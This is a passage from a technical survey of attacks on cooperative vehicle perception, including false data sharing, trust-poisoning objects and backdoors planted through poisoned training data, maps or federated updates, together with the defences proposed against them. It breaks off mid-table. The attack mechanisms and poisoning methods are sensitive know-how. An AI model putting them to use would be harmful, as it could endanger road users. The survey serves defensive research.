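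Tu's cruder attack added an average of 56 false boxes per frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way, which are obvious grounds for software to reject the data. An inserted car also has no history, so a tracker will usually wait several frames before accepting it. PosePert instead changes the apparent position of a car that the tracker already follows, and the planner then responds to an apparent lane change.

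Zhang, Zhang and Mao called a prediction dangerous if it placed the other car within 3 metres of the victim. In simulated data, this happened in 25 to 46 percent of cases when the attacker knew the victim's prediction network and in 38 to 50 percent when the victim used a different one. The second network was probably easier to mislead because it extended small tracking errors further into the future. The paper's headline figure of up to 50 percent comes from simulation, while the share on V2X-Real was only 7 to 11 percent.

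The researchers also ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the victim could react. When they made a car appear closer to the victim's lane, the victim braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 runs and slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h. When they made a stopped car in the lane appear to be outside it, the victim braked too late in 4 of 10 runs. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and some runs ended in a crash at 12 to 14 km/h. But the attacker's car was the only one sharing data with the victim, so no honest vehicle's data contradicted the false data. The attacker also searched for favourable roads in advance, and on some of them the victim didn't brake when the researchers repeated the run.

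Lin and colleagues' own attack, Pretend Benign, instead concentrates its errors where the victim can't see. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that such errors are usually too far away to matter, and show a scene where the nearest is more than 20 metres from the victim. This argument is weaker in towns, where a parked van can hide a pedestrian a few metres from the car's path.

### Why detection accuracy is a poor measure of danger

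Many studies judge an attack by how far it lowers average precision, but this score does not reflect how dangerous each error is. In a scene with 20 cars, an attack that hides one of them lowers the share of cars found by 5 percentage points, whether the hidden car is parked 60 metres away or about to cross the victim's path.

The attack that lowers average precision more may be the less dangerous one, because a vehicle that recognises an attack can discard the data. When Tao and colleagues repeated the earlier attacks, Tu's attack lowered average precision by 62.7 points, but every detector they tried caught it. The targeted insertion attack lowered average precision by only 1.9 points but succeeded in 92.4 percent of cases.

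Average precision may not register PosePert at all. It usually counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. If an attacker shifts the box of a car 1.8 metres wide sideways by 0.5 metres, the overlap is

(1.8 − 0.5) / (1.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.57,

so the score treats the shifted box as correct.

Prediction error also does not reliably show how much an attack affects the vehicle's driving. In one failed PosePert attack, the predicted path was wrong by an average of 6.6 metres, but it curved away from the victim and never came closer than 8 metres. Developers learn more from the time left before a collision, the closest predicted distance and the number of unnecessary stops, measured in tests where the vehicle can react.

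### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these results come from OPV2V, a dataset of connected cars simulated in CARLA. Simulated vehicles have cleaner data than real ones, and the scenes are less varied than they may seem. The 102 simulated cases in which Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested effects on driving come from 13 scenarios and include only cars that passed close to the victim. Results on V2X-Real suggest that simulation can overstate the danger several times over, but 45 cases are too few to say by how much.

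Most attacks also assume that the attacker knows the receiver's model. Like earlier work, *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) assumes that every vehicle runs the same model. Tao and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that vehicles need matching models to interpret each other's features, so an attacker who takes over one car gets a copy of the model. This is plausible for cars from one manufacturer but less so for a system that several companies share.

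To test attacks without knowledge of the target model, Lin and colleagues designed them on five models and used them against a sixth that the attacker had never seen. Average precision on five unseen models ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 before the attack. The attack lowered it to between 0.59 and 0.73, compared with 0.16 to 0.62 when the attacker knew the model. By this imperfect measure, not knowing the model weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. On V2V4Real, another real-road dataset, average precision was 0.40 when the attacker didn't know the model and 0.32 when it did, compared with 0.55 when the receiver excluded the attacker. PosePert also succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases against a car with a different encoder, when both cars translated their features into a common format.

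All the models are academic software, and PosePert assumes separate modules for tracking, prediction and planning. A network that plans directly from sensor data might respond differently. The attacks are also short. PosePert's scenario tests on recorded data alter three frames. Khan and colleagues criticise research on perception attacks in general for its short-term tests.

Feature sharing is not known to be common in production cars, and no carmaker appears to have announced a production model that fuses neural features from other companies' vehicles. In May 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *Connected and Cooperative Automated Driving at the ITS European Congress 2026* described European projects as still moving from fragmented demonstrations to practical services. The CAR 2 CAR Forum, an industry event, likewise describes cooperative systems as moving from pilots to wider deployment.

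Systems already in use mostly exchange simpler messages. *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025), a presentation on European road-safety messaging, reports that vehicles and roadside equipment exchange millions of safety messages in standard formats. Shared object lists are also closer to practical use than shared features. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Testing; Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024) provides tests for a service that lets vehicles and roadside units share information about the objects they detect.

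This service resembles late fusion, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues found the easiest type to attack by insertion. An attacker can add a false car to a list without any knowledge of a neural network. The immediate harm may be smaller, because the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP lists such messages under speed assistance and local hazards. A false message would more likely cause a mistaken warning than automatic braking, but that would change if carmakers let vehicles brake or steer in response to the same data.

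## Detecting vehicles that send false data

A receiving vehicle can't inspect the laser points behind another vehicle's features or object list, but it can check whether several vehicles' data agree. Proposed defences compare the space each vehicle sees as free, the objects it detects, the neural features it sends, or its record over time. These defences treat disagreement as a sign of false data, so they need a second source to compare and can wrongly exclude a vehicle when honest ones disagree.

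### Comparing free and occupied space

Zhang, Jin and colleagues developed Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) alongside their attacks. Every vehicle sends a simple map of its surroundings in addition to its usual data:

1. Each vehicle uses its HD map to discard laser points off the road, removes the points on the ground, and groups the rest into objects.
2. It marks each object's outline as occupied and the ground in front of the nearest object in each direction as free. Everything else is unknown, including anything more than about 50 metres away.
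3. It sends this map, about 10 kilobytes, with each object's estimated motion. The receiver uses the motion to bring all the maps to the same moment.
4. The receiver looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. If the area is large enough, it raises an alert and treats the place as unknown, unless its own sensors cover it.
5. It merges the maps and compares them with the objects detected from the shared data. A detected car in free space suggests an insertion. An occupied patch of road with no detected object suggests a removal.

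An attacker can send a false map that causes no contradiction in step 4, so detection depends on comparing honest maps with the detected objects in step 5. The attacker could also create many contradictions to blank out parts of the merged map, but the receiver would still have its own map. With that map alone, CAD found a smaller share of all detection errors, including ordinary ones. The share fell from 80 to 70 percent for insertions in intermediate fusion and from 43 to 29 percent for removals.

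CAD detected 81 to 84 percent of the targeted attacks in the paper's results table, although the abstract gives 91.5 percent. The check took 92 milliseconds, just within a lidar cycle. CAD also depends on the HD map in step 1, so if a forged map left out a lane, CAD might discard the laser points of the cars in it.

Small errors can stay below CAD's area threshold, which Zhang, Zhang and Mao put at about 2.7 square metres. If their PosePert attack shifts the box of a 4-metre car sideways by half a metre, the box covers only 2 square metres of free road. Existing defences detected fewer than 13 percent of PosePert attacks. The researchers' defence, PoseGuard, checks for anomalies around the individual objects that affect the driving plan. It detected 58 to 84 percent of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

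### Comparing detected objects

ROBOSAC, a defence from 2023, uses the receiver's own detections as the reference:

1. The receiver detects objects from its own sensor data alone.
2. It picks a random group of partners, fuses their data and detects objects again.
3. It calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, which is the number of matching objects divided by the number of different objects on both lists together.
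4. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it accepts the group. Otherwise it tries another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Suppose the receiver detects ten cars, and a group containing an attacker detects nine of them because the attacker has hidden one. The similarity is 9 / (10 + 9 − 9) = 0.9. An honest group that detects the same ten cars and ten more that the receiver can't see scores only 10 / (10 + 20 − 10) = 0.5. A threshold strict enough to detect the missing car would therefore also reject the most useful partners. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold at 0.3 and found that ROBOSAC rejected only 4 percent of attackers who removed a single car.

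ROBOSAC also needs more attempts as the number of attackers grows. With two attackers among four partners, only one of the six possible pairs contains no attacker. *All Vehicles Can Lie* measured an average of 7.1 checks per frame.

That paper also drops the assumption that the receiver's own sensor data is honest, since someone could attack its lidar. Its method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), uses the previous frame as the reference:

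1. The receiver assumes that its first frame is correct. It compares each later object list with the last reliable one. The similarity is normally about 0.8 and rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack.
2. If the similarity drops below a threshold, the receiver splits all the vehicles, including itself, into two groups and detects objects from each group's data. If a group's result matches the reference, the receiver credits each member with a pass.
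3. It estimates the number of attackers from the share of passes. With *k* attackers placed at random, a group contains none of them with a probability of about 1/2ᵏ. If the share of passes is η, then k ≈ log₂(1/η), so a share of one quarter suggests two attackers.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each vehicle is to be honest, puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group for the next frame, and repeats until the estimate settles. It then excludes the vehicles that have never passed.

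With five vehicles, PRBI averaged 2.5 checks per frame and identified every attacker within about four frames. In one setting it also misclassified 6 percent of the honest vehicles. With 15 vehicles, identifying the attackers took about 100 frames, or 10 seconds at ten frames a second, and with 20 it took up to 500 frames, or 50 seconds.

The attacks in these tests disrupted detection across the whole scene. If an attacker hid only one car out of 20, the similarity would still be 0.95 and PRBI would not detect the attack. An attacker might also escape detection by changing the scene gradually, because the reference is always a recent frame. Although PRBI allows for false data from the receiver's sensors, it still relies on the receiver's computer to run the checks correctly.

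### Comparing neural features

LUCIA, a defence from 2025, compares the feature grids directly and doesn't need to detect any objects first:

1. The receiver shrinks each vehicle's grid by combining neighbouring cells, then scales the grids so that their overall strength doesn't matter.
2. For each pair of vehicles, it adds up the absolute differences between their grids.
3. It gives less trust to vehicles whose features differ more from the others'.
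4. The fusion step uses this trust to reduce the weight of suspicious vehicles.

Changing a few grid cells has little effect on the total difference. Zhang, Zhang and Mao report that PosePert alters about 50 of 140,000 cells, which changes LUCIA's trust scores by less than 0.02 on average.

Several attackers can also make one another look trustworthy. Suppose two honest vehicles differ by 1, an honest vehicle and an attacker by 2, and two attackers by 0.5. With three honest vehicles and one attacker, the attacker's average difference is 2 and an honest vehicle's is 1.33. If a second attacker joins, the averages become 1.63 for each attacker and 1.5 for each honest vehicle, which are hard to tell apart. With three attackers and two honest vehicles, the attackers average 1.25 and the honest vehicles 1.75, so LUCIA would trust the attackers more.

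*GLST* measured this effect with Pretend Benign, the attack that concentrates errors where the receiver sees little. LUCIA kept average precision at 0.85 with one attacker. With two attackers, the score fell to 0.25, barely above the 0.22 without a defence. With three, it was 0.13, below the 0.17 without a defence.

The defence that the paper proposes, Global-Local Structural Trust (GLST), combines three comparisons:

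1. It measures the overall difference between feature grids, much as LUCIA does.
2. It selects cells where the receiver's features respond strongly but its detections are uncertain. There it measures how far each partner's features lie from a reference, at three levels of detail. The reference is the receiver's own features if there are at most three vehicles, and otherwise an average weighted by the trust from step 1.
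3. It compares the pattern of each partner's features in those cells with the receiver's own pattern.
4. It adds the three trust scores with weights of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and uses the total to adjust each partner's weight in the fusion.

Average precision was 0.82 with one Pretend Benign attacker, 0.79 with two, and 0.67 with three or four. Each attacker prepared its false features independently, so a coordinated group might do more damage. The results tables omit the score of a receiver that ignores all its partners, so it is unclear how much of the 0.67 comes from sharing. GLST may offer little protection in the receiver's blind spots, because a fully hidden object is unlikely to produce the strong response that step 2 looks for.

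### Comparing a vehicle's reports over time

MATE, another defence from 2025, builds up a trust score from many reports:

1. The receiver links reports of the same object across frames into a track.
2. It works out which tracks each partner should be able to see. It counts a matching report as evidence for the partner and a missing one as evidence against it.
3. It updates its trust in the partner, and in the existence of each object, by Bayesian statistics.

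In a simple version, trust is α / (α + β), where α counts the evidence for the partner and β the evidence against, much like the counting rule in subjective logic. Suppose both counts start at 1, and an attacker hides one car but correctly reports 19 others for ten frames. The attacker's trust is then 191/202, or 0.95, and is still 0.95 after a hundred frames. Liu and colleagues call this effect cross-object evidence dilution.

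They designed SABER to prevent it by keeping a separate score for each combination of partner and object:

1. The receiver first calculates the same broad trust score as MATE.
2. For each partner and nearby object, it keeps a running total that rises when the partner omits an object it should see, or reports one that no established track supports. The total falls after normal reports but never below zero. Only combinations whose total passes a threshold go on to the next step.
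3. From the other vehicles' reports alone, the receiver estimates the probability *q* that the object exists. It weights each agreement or contradiction in proportion to |2q − 1|, so the evidence counts for nothing if the others leave the question open (q = 0.5).
4. It calculates a trust score for that partner and object, including recent contradictions from step 2.
5. The partner's final trust is the lowest of its scores. The receiver flags any partner below 0.1.

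In the example, the score for the hidden car alone would be 1/12, or 0.08, even without extra weighting, so the receiver would flag the attacker. Leaving the partner's own reports out of step 3 is essential: when Liu and colleagues included them, detection of single-car removals in late fusion fell from 90 to 6 percent at the same threshold. SABER may miss attacks that last only one or two frames, or that switch targets before enough evidence builds up.

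### Reported results

The table gives average precision (AP) at an overlap threshold of 0.5. "Flagged" gives the share of attackers, then the share of honest partners, that the defence flagged or rejected.

| Defence | Test | Dataset and fusion | Attack | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Zhang, Jin and colleagues | OPV2V, early and intermediate | One car inserted or removed | 1 | 81–84% of attacks detected, 2–6% false alarms |
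| ROBOSAC | Liu and colleagues | OPV2V, intermediate | One car removed | 1 | Flagged: 4%, 4% |
| LUCIA | Same | Same | Same | 1 | Flagged: 30%, 28% |
| MATE | Same | Same | Same | 1 | Flagged: 95%, 26% |
| SABER | Same | Same | Same | 1 | Flagged: 86%, 1% |
| MATE | Same | OPV2V, late | One car inserted | 1 | Flagged: 11%, 10% |
| SABER | Same | Same | Same | 1 | Flagged: 100%, 6% |
| ROBOSAC | *GLST* | OPV2V, intermediate | Pretend Benign | 1; 4 | AP 0.49; 0.50 |
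| LUCIA | Same | Same | Same | 1; 4 | AP 0.85; 0.11 |
| GLST | Same | Same | Same | 1; 4 | AP 0.82; 0.67 |
| PRBI | *All Vehicles Can Lie* | V2X-Sim, intermediate | Errors across the scene | 2 of 5 vehicles | AP 0.69 |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. CAD's detection figure counts suspicious places rather than identified attackers, and its false-alarm figure isn't the share of honest vehicles wrongly flagged. The AP scores measure how well the receiver detects objects after the defence has acted, not whether the defence excluded the right vehicle. Results also vary with the type of attack. LUCIA flagged only 30 percent of attackers in the removal test shown, but 91 percent of those using SOMBRA, a removal attack that alters the whole feature grid.

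PRBI scores 0.69, compared with 0.17 under attack without a defence, 0.56 for a vehicle working alone and 0.81 when vehicles share honest data. According to the paper's abstract, PRBI restores precision to between 79.4 and 86.9 percent of its level before the attack, but according to the results, these percentages are the share of the lost precision that it recovers.

The choice of threshold affects the comparison between MATE and SABER, since a lower one would make MATE flag fewer attackers and fewer honest vehicles. But SABER also did better on a measure that covers all thresholds. In the intermediate-fusion removal test, SABER gave a random attacker a lower score than a random honest vehicle 96 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for MATE.

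False alarms are a problem even when nobody attacks. In clean frames from the late-fusion removal test, MATE flagged 22.8 percent of partners and SABER 1.5 percent. If errors were independent, a receiver with four honest partners would flag at least one of them 64 percent of the time with MATE and 6 percent with SABER. All the results in the table come from simulated driving, and each time the researchers compared their own defence with rivals they had configured themselves.

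### A pedestrian with one honest witness

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The receiver and two of its partners can't see her. An honest oncoming car reports her, but the attacker's car, which can also see her, reports a clear road.

If every vehicle has an equal vote, the honest car's report of the pedestrian is outvoted four to one. If only vehicles with a view can vote, the result is a tie. In late fusion, voting helps the attacker, because without a vote the honest car's report would stay on the merged list.

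ROBOSAC would give the attacker a higher similarity score than the honest car. If the receiver sees ten other objects, the attacker's list matches the receiver's perfectly, while the honest car's extra pedestrian lowers its similarity to 10/11, or 0.91. Both would pass a threshold of 0.3, but a threshold above 0.91 would exclude the honest car.

CAD would detect that the two cars' maps conflict, mark the place as unknown and might raise an alert, but it couldn't tell which car was wrong. A pedestrian also covers far less than 2.7 square metres, so CAD needs a lower threshold to detect one. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues chose thresholds for pedestrians, CAD detected about 38 percent of removals with a false-alarm rate of 14 percent. The paper's other results suggest that it swapped the labels of these two rates, so they are reversed here.

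If the two cars are equally trusted, SABER's evidence against each is equally strong. In a simplified case, *q* starts from one count for the pedestrian's existence and one against. When the receiver assesses the attacker, the honest car's report raises *q* to 2/3, which the attacker's omission contradicts. When it assesses the honest car, the attacker's omission lowers *q* to 1/3, which the honest car's report contradicts by the same amount, so both cars lose the same amount of trust. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a dispute can stay unresolved. An attacker can prepare for it by sending accurate data beforehand to build trust.

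Sharing therefore helps most in the places that the fewest vehicles can see. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6 percent of the area within 30 metres of the victim, and 99.9 percent within 10 metres. This suggests that completely unobserved areas are rare near the victim, at least in simulated scenes with three to five connected cars. But these figures don't show how much of the area two honest vehicles could see, and it would take two to outvote an attacker.

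As with a disputed map, the receiving vehicle could slow gently until its own sensors can detect what is at the reported location. But an attacker could then slow traffic by reporting nonexistent pedestrians where no honest vehicle can see.

### Making an honest vehicle look false

An attacker can also exploit these defences without joining the network. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustFlip, in which the attacker places a specially shaped object on the road. Lidar software usually detects it as a vehicle from the side but tends to miss it from directly behind. The victim, an honest car behind the object, doesn't report it, while other honest cars do. The defence then treats the victim as the source of false data and gives its reports less weight or excludes the car.

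The researchers describe a trade-off between detecting attacks and blaming the right vehicle. To catch an attacker who hides one car, a defence has to react when a vehicle disagrees with the others about a single object. TrustFlip produces the same disagreement with honest data. ROBOSAC mostly resists TrustFlip because one object hardly changes its comparison of whole scenes, but for the same reason it misses attackers who hide one car. LUCIA resisted TrustFlip better when it combined more neighbouring cells, but this also smoothed away evidence of real attacks.

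The table shows how often each defence penalised the victim and, for comparison, an ordinary car in the same place. MADE, another defence, compares both detected objects and features. The last column shows the result with TrustReflect, the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Defence and dataset | Ordinary car | TrustFlip | TrustFlip with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, OPV2V | 13% | 88% | 29% |
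| MATE, V2X-Real | 28% | 55% | 25% |
| MADE, OPV2V | 10% | 52% | 9% |
| LUCIA, OPV2V | 32% | 33% | 10% |

These figures are for the object shape that worked best against MATE and MADE. Another shape raised LUCIA's rate from 37 to 57 percent with a different fusion model. CAD reported a contradiction at the object in about half the frames, but the researchers counted each such report as a success whether or not CAD attributed the contradiction to the victim.

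The evidence for the trade-off comes from five defences and doesn't prove that every sensitive defence must blame the wrong vehicle. SABER is a good candidate for the next test because it keeps evidence of repeated disagreement about a single object, so an honest victim that misses the object for many frames could get a very low score. SABER's main evaluation doesn't include this attack.

The attack affects detection less than it affects trust. Across all the test scenes, the largest drop in average precision was 6.0 points, for LUCIA on OPV2V. But LUCIA penalised the victim almost as often with an ordinary car, so most of that drop probably occurred because the object was hard to detect. With MATE, average precision fell by 4.2 points. When the researchers selected scenes that favoured the attacker, the largest drop was 13 points. Excluding the victim from every frame of ordinary scenes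 lowered average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the model.

Liu and colleagues also built two full-size prototypes and scanned them on a closed road. Detection software missed them from behind but found them from the side. All the vehicles were stationary, and the researchers tested the effect on trust only with recorded or simulated data. They also assume the attacker knows the detection model and the defence when designing the object.

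In TrustReflect, each vehicle applies the defence's test to its own data, marks any suspicious region as uncertain, and sends the marking with its message. Receivers then leave that region out when they calculate trust. This needs one extra message field and no retraining. With TrustReflect on OPV2V, MATE still penalised the victim in 29 percent of cases, about three times the rate for an ordinary car.

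A dishonest vehicle can also avoid a penalty by marking a region as uncertain. It can't insert a false car this way, because receivers exclude its data for that region from the fusion. But it can mark the place where a pedestrian is standing and withhold what it sees there without losing trust. The main results don't show how well the defences catch attackers once vehicles can mark regions as uncertain.

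## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Excluding a dishonest vehicle stops its messages but doesn't repair a network that a developer has already trained on that vehicle's data. The developer may also send the faulty network to vehicles that never had contact with the attacker.

### From recorded drives to a new network

Developers improve driving networks by repeating a cycle. Companies publish few details, but the cycle generally has four steps:

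1. **Selection.** A fleet records far more than anyone can store or label, so software in the vehicles mainly keeps short recordings of unusual events, such as hard braking or a disagreement between the map and the cameras.
2. **Labelling.** Other software adds the answers the network should learn, such as the outline of each car or the position of each lane line. It can use a larger network than a vehicle could run, later frames from the same drive, or an existing map.
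3. **Review.** People check some of the labels and correct mistakes.
4. **Retraining.** The developer trains the network on old and new data, tests it on separate recordings, and sends it to the fleet.

An attacker could stage an unusual event, such as placing an odd object that makes passing cars brake, and get many recordings of it into the training set. Labelling often involves outside companies. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* that the driving dataset nuScenes credits Scale AI for labels and that another, BDD100K, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Reviewers can correct a label that looks wrong, but they have little reason to reject a correctly labelled scene just because it contains a strange object.

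### When the map supplies the labels

*Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (Blumberg, Merkert et al., 2026) examines the use of HD maps to label recordings from consumer cars. Software takes the car's recorded pose, cuts out the surrounding piece of the map, and uses that piece as the correct answer for the camera images. If the pose is wrong, the lane lines in the label are in the wrong place.

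To measure the harm, the researchers added pose errors to the Argoverse 2 training drives, trained a version of MapTRv2 on the resulting labels, and tested it against correct labels.

| Error in the training poses | Share of training data affected | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.8 |
| Drift of up to 2 metres and 1 degree | Half | 43.1 |
| Same drift | All | 38.9 |
| Smooth wandering of up to 1 metre | All | 37.8 |
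| Smooth wandering of up to 2 metres | All | 27.0 |

Drift in half the data lowered the score by 2.7 points and drift in all of it by 6.9, so the correct half made up for some of the harm. Blumberg and colleagues conclude that heading errors matter more than position errors, but their results support this only for large heading errors. Smooth heading errors of up to half a degree, with no position error, lowered the score by only 0.1.

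No published study appears to have traced the effect of a deliberately false map on a network retrained with it, so that this attack would work is an inference. One false road edge would affect only the recordings of that road, a tiny share of the data. To change the network's behaviour elsewhere, the attacker would probably need to falsify the map at many places that share a visible feature, so that the network learned to connect that feature with the false lane. If the test labels came from the same map, the false lane would be scored as correct.

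*Generation of Training Data from HD Maps in the Lanelet2 Framework* (2024) recommends validating a map before generating labels from it and linking each label to its map element. A developer who discovers a false map entry can then find every label generated from it. The validation checks whether the map is consistent with traffic rules and traffic flow, so it has the same limits as other rule checks.

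### How a backdoor forms

With *n* clean examples and *m* poisoned ones, training minimises the network's average error,

(total error on clean examples + total error on poisoned examples) / (n + m).

In a simple backdoor attack, each poisoned example contains the trigger and the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Because the clean examples don't contain the trigger, the network can reduce its error on both the clean and the poisoned examples. It learns the ordinary task, plus an exception for the trigger. A test on clean examples measures only how well the network does the ordinary task, not how it responds to the trigger.

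A reviewer may notice that a poisoned image's label doesn't match the picture. A clean-label attack avoids this by adding the trigger and leaving every label correct. However, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains that the network will probably ignore the trigger if it can recognise the object from its ordinary features. The attacker therefore has to make the object harder to recognise or the trigger easier to learn.

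An attacker can also poison training data by changing only the labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced an attack of this kind called FLIP. The attacker trains a network with an ordinary backdoor and records how it changes during training. A program then searches for false labels on clean images that would make a new network change in the same way. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. After they changed 3 percent of the 50,000 training labels, the network classified 99.7 percent of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the image. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6 to 89.5 percent. With a small patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded only 32.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent in the original study.

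Like FLIP, a false map lets an attacker change the labels without changing the camera images. But FLIP chooses each label separately, while one false map entry changes the labels for every drive past that place, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that the attack would work through a map.

### A lidar trigger with correct labels

Parsons and Li (2026) present a clean-label attack on lidar object detection in *MIRAGE*. (An unrelated method of the same name alters camera images.) A program starts with 250 laser points spread through a ball 1 metre in radius and rearranges them until a detector available to the attacker detects a car there. The researchers added copies of these points to a car in 16 of the 3,260 training frames, or 0.5 percent, and left the labels unchanged. They then continued training PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, on this data.

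At test time, they added the same points to 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. PointPillars reported a car in place of 63 percent of the pedestrians and 83 percent of the cyclists. It missed most of the others altogether.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the backdoor. Parsons and Li don't report what an unpoisoned PointPillars does with the trigger, and points designed to look like a car to one detector may also fool another. When Parsons and Li trained and tested with randomly arranged points instead, the detector reported 42 percent of the people as cars and missed the other 58 percent. The total share of people misclassified or missed also varied little with the amount of poison, so a dense cluster of points may hide a person even from a clean detector. The success measure is lenient, since it counts any car reported within 3 metres with a confidence of at least 0.1.

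The poisoned detector's mAP on clean data was 57.5, 6.1 points below the original detector's. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of the drop to the extra training, because the version with random points lost 7.7 points. They didn't give the original detector the same extra training on clean data, which would have shown whether the extra training caused the drop.

The attack also worked less well on SECOND, a detector with a different design. With 10 percent of the training frames poisoned, SECOND labeled 47.5 percent of the people as cars when the trigger was the designed one and 56.5 percent when it was random points. The designed trigger did better only in the count of confident detections.

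Parsons and Li's threat model allows the attacker to insert altered recordings into the training set, but they write in their conclusion that the attacker only needs to place an object where data-collection cars will pass. Their experiments fit the first description, because they used software to add the points to existing recordings. They suggest a physical design but haven't built it. They report that an earlier lidar backdoor, from 2022, worked with physical objects, but its attacker also changed the labels.

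Attackers can also poison the data that vehicles share with each other. Parsons and Li describe BadMDA, a 2025 attack in which a hostile vehicle sends altered neural features while another vehicle's network is adapting to new data, so that the network learns to miss objects.

### Mud, cones and the movement of other cars

In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is an ordinary sight such as a patch of mud or a traffic cone. A program finds where on the road a change to the image most affects the lane detector, and a diffusion model paints the trigger there. The poisoned labels remove the lanes, shift them sideways by 60 pixels, or rotate them by 9 degrees. Choosing the position helped only moderately, raising the average success rate on two of the detectors by about 3 and 7 points over random placement.

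The researchers also photographed real cones on closed roads by day and night. The poisoned detector shifted the lanes in its output as intended with a 57 percent success rate over 100 images, but the researchers did not use that output to drive a car.

Chen and colleagues used the movement of other cars as the trigger. Their driving agents learn by offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from recorded actions and a reward for each one. In the poisoned recordings, two cars pass the agent's car at once, one on each side, and the agent turns sharply left and gets a high reward. The researchers also added an equal number of decoy recordings, in which similar traffic appears but the agent drives correctly. Agents trained without decoys also failed in every drive with similar traffic that wasn't the trigger, compared with 0 to 11 percent of those drives for agents trained with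 decoys.

The attack worked less reliably on agents that only imitate recorded driving. On the hardest map, such an agent failed to reach its destination in 35 percent of drives without the trigger and 31 percent with it. The attack also requires more access than a labelling company would normally have, because the attacker changes the recorded steering commands and rewards.

| | Lidar (Parsons and Li) | Lanes (Liao and colleagues) | Driving agents (Chen and colleagues) |
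|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Some training recordings; no access to the target network | Training set, its labels and knowledge of the network | Training set, including actions and rewards; no knowledge of the training method |
| Share poisoned | 0.5% | 10% | 10%, plus as many decoys |
| Success | 73% reported as cars | 67–76% on city roads, 81–95% on highways, depending on the network | Every drive failed when two cars passed together |
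| Clean performance | mAP down 6.1 points | Accuracy down 0.1–3.1 points | Failures unchanged at 0% on the easy map, up from 18% to 33% on the hard one |
| Physical test | None | 57% success on 100 photographs | None; simulator only |

The driving results in the table are for the best-performing training method and the sudden left turn. When the trigger required one car to brake while another overtook, the failure rate was 56 to 90 percent.

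A small percentage can still mean a lot of data. Ten percent of the larger lane dataset is about 8,800 images, and 0.5 percent of a ten-million-frame fleet dataset would be 50,000 frames. None of these studies tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. If the number matters more, a large fleet dataset offers less protection than the percentages suggest.

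Other research extends backdoors to different parts of the driving system. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) attacks networks that assign every pixel to a category such as road or car, and includes a trigger that works only on a particular object, such as the back of a red car. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets video world models, a kind of network that Bee Maps offers training data for. The attack adds a rider to the input frames but leaves the rider out of the future frames the network should predict, so the network learns to predict a clear road.

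The trigger can also be in a map. *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (2024) reports that backdoor attacks on networks that plan a path from an input map had high success rates when 5 percent of the training data was poisoned. If such a planner used a crowdsourced map, an attacker might activate the backdoor by reporting a small, apparently harmless change, but the trigger would have to survive the map supplier's processing.

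### Training without collecting the data

In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of the network on its own recordings and sends only the changes to the network's numbers, called an update. The operator averages the updates and applies the result to the shared network:

new network = old network + (update₁ + … + updateₙ) / n.

Federated learning protects drivers' privacy, but the operator can no longer inspect the training examples. One attacker among 100 vehicles can multiply a false update by 100 to cancel out the averaging of updates across the fleet. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard averaging method assumes honest participants.

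Robust aggregation limits the effect of extreme updates. The operator can take the median of each number across all updates or use Krum, which selects an update close to many others. Like the median of map reports, these methods depend on an honest majority. *Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* also cites attacks that use fake participants or exploit the aggregation method. A single attacker can send a false update that stays within the normal range. An honest update can look extreme, for example if only a few cars have driven in snow, and discarding it would lose the rare experience the developer wanted.

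There is little direct evidence on poisoning attacks against driving perception. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes Krum and the median for a network that detects false messages between vehicles, but reports no experiments. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) tests poisoning and backdoor attacks, but also in a network that detects threats rather than road users.

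### Why a clean test proves little

Suppose a developer tests a network on 10,000 clean images. If none contains the trigger, the backdoor's success rate doesn't affect the score. If one does, a wrong answer on that image lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. This is much smaller than the variation between training runs in Dey and Islam's experiments, where the clean accuracy of poisoned networks varied by about 0.35 points.

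A backdoor can slightly lower a network's accuracy on clean inputs, but a developer usually has no identical network trained on clean data for comparison. Accidental errors may be easier to notice. In experiments by Blumberg and colleagues, pose errors lowered mAP by up to 18.8 points, while the lane backdoor reduced accuracy by at most 3.1 points. The two scores measure different things, but a deliberate attack can cause harm on examples that the test doesn't cover.

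### What the other defences caught and missed

Liao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested several defences against their own attacks.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
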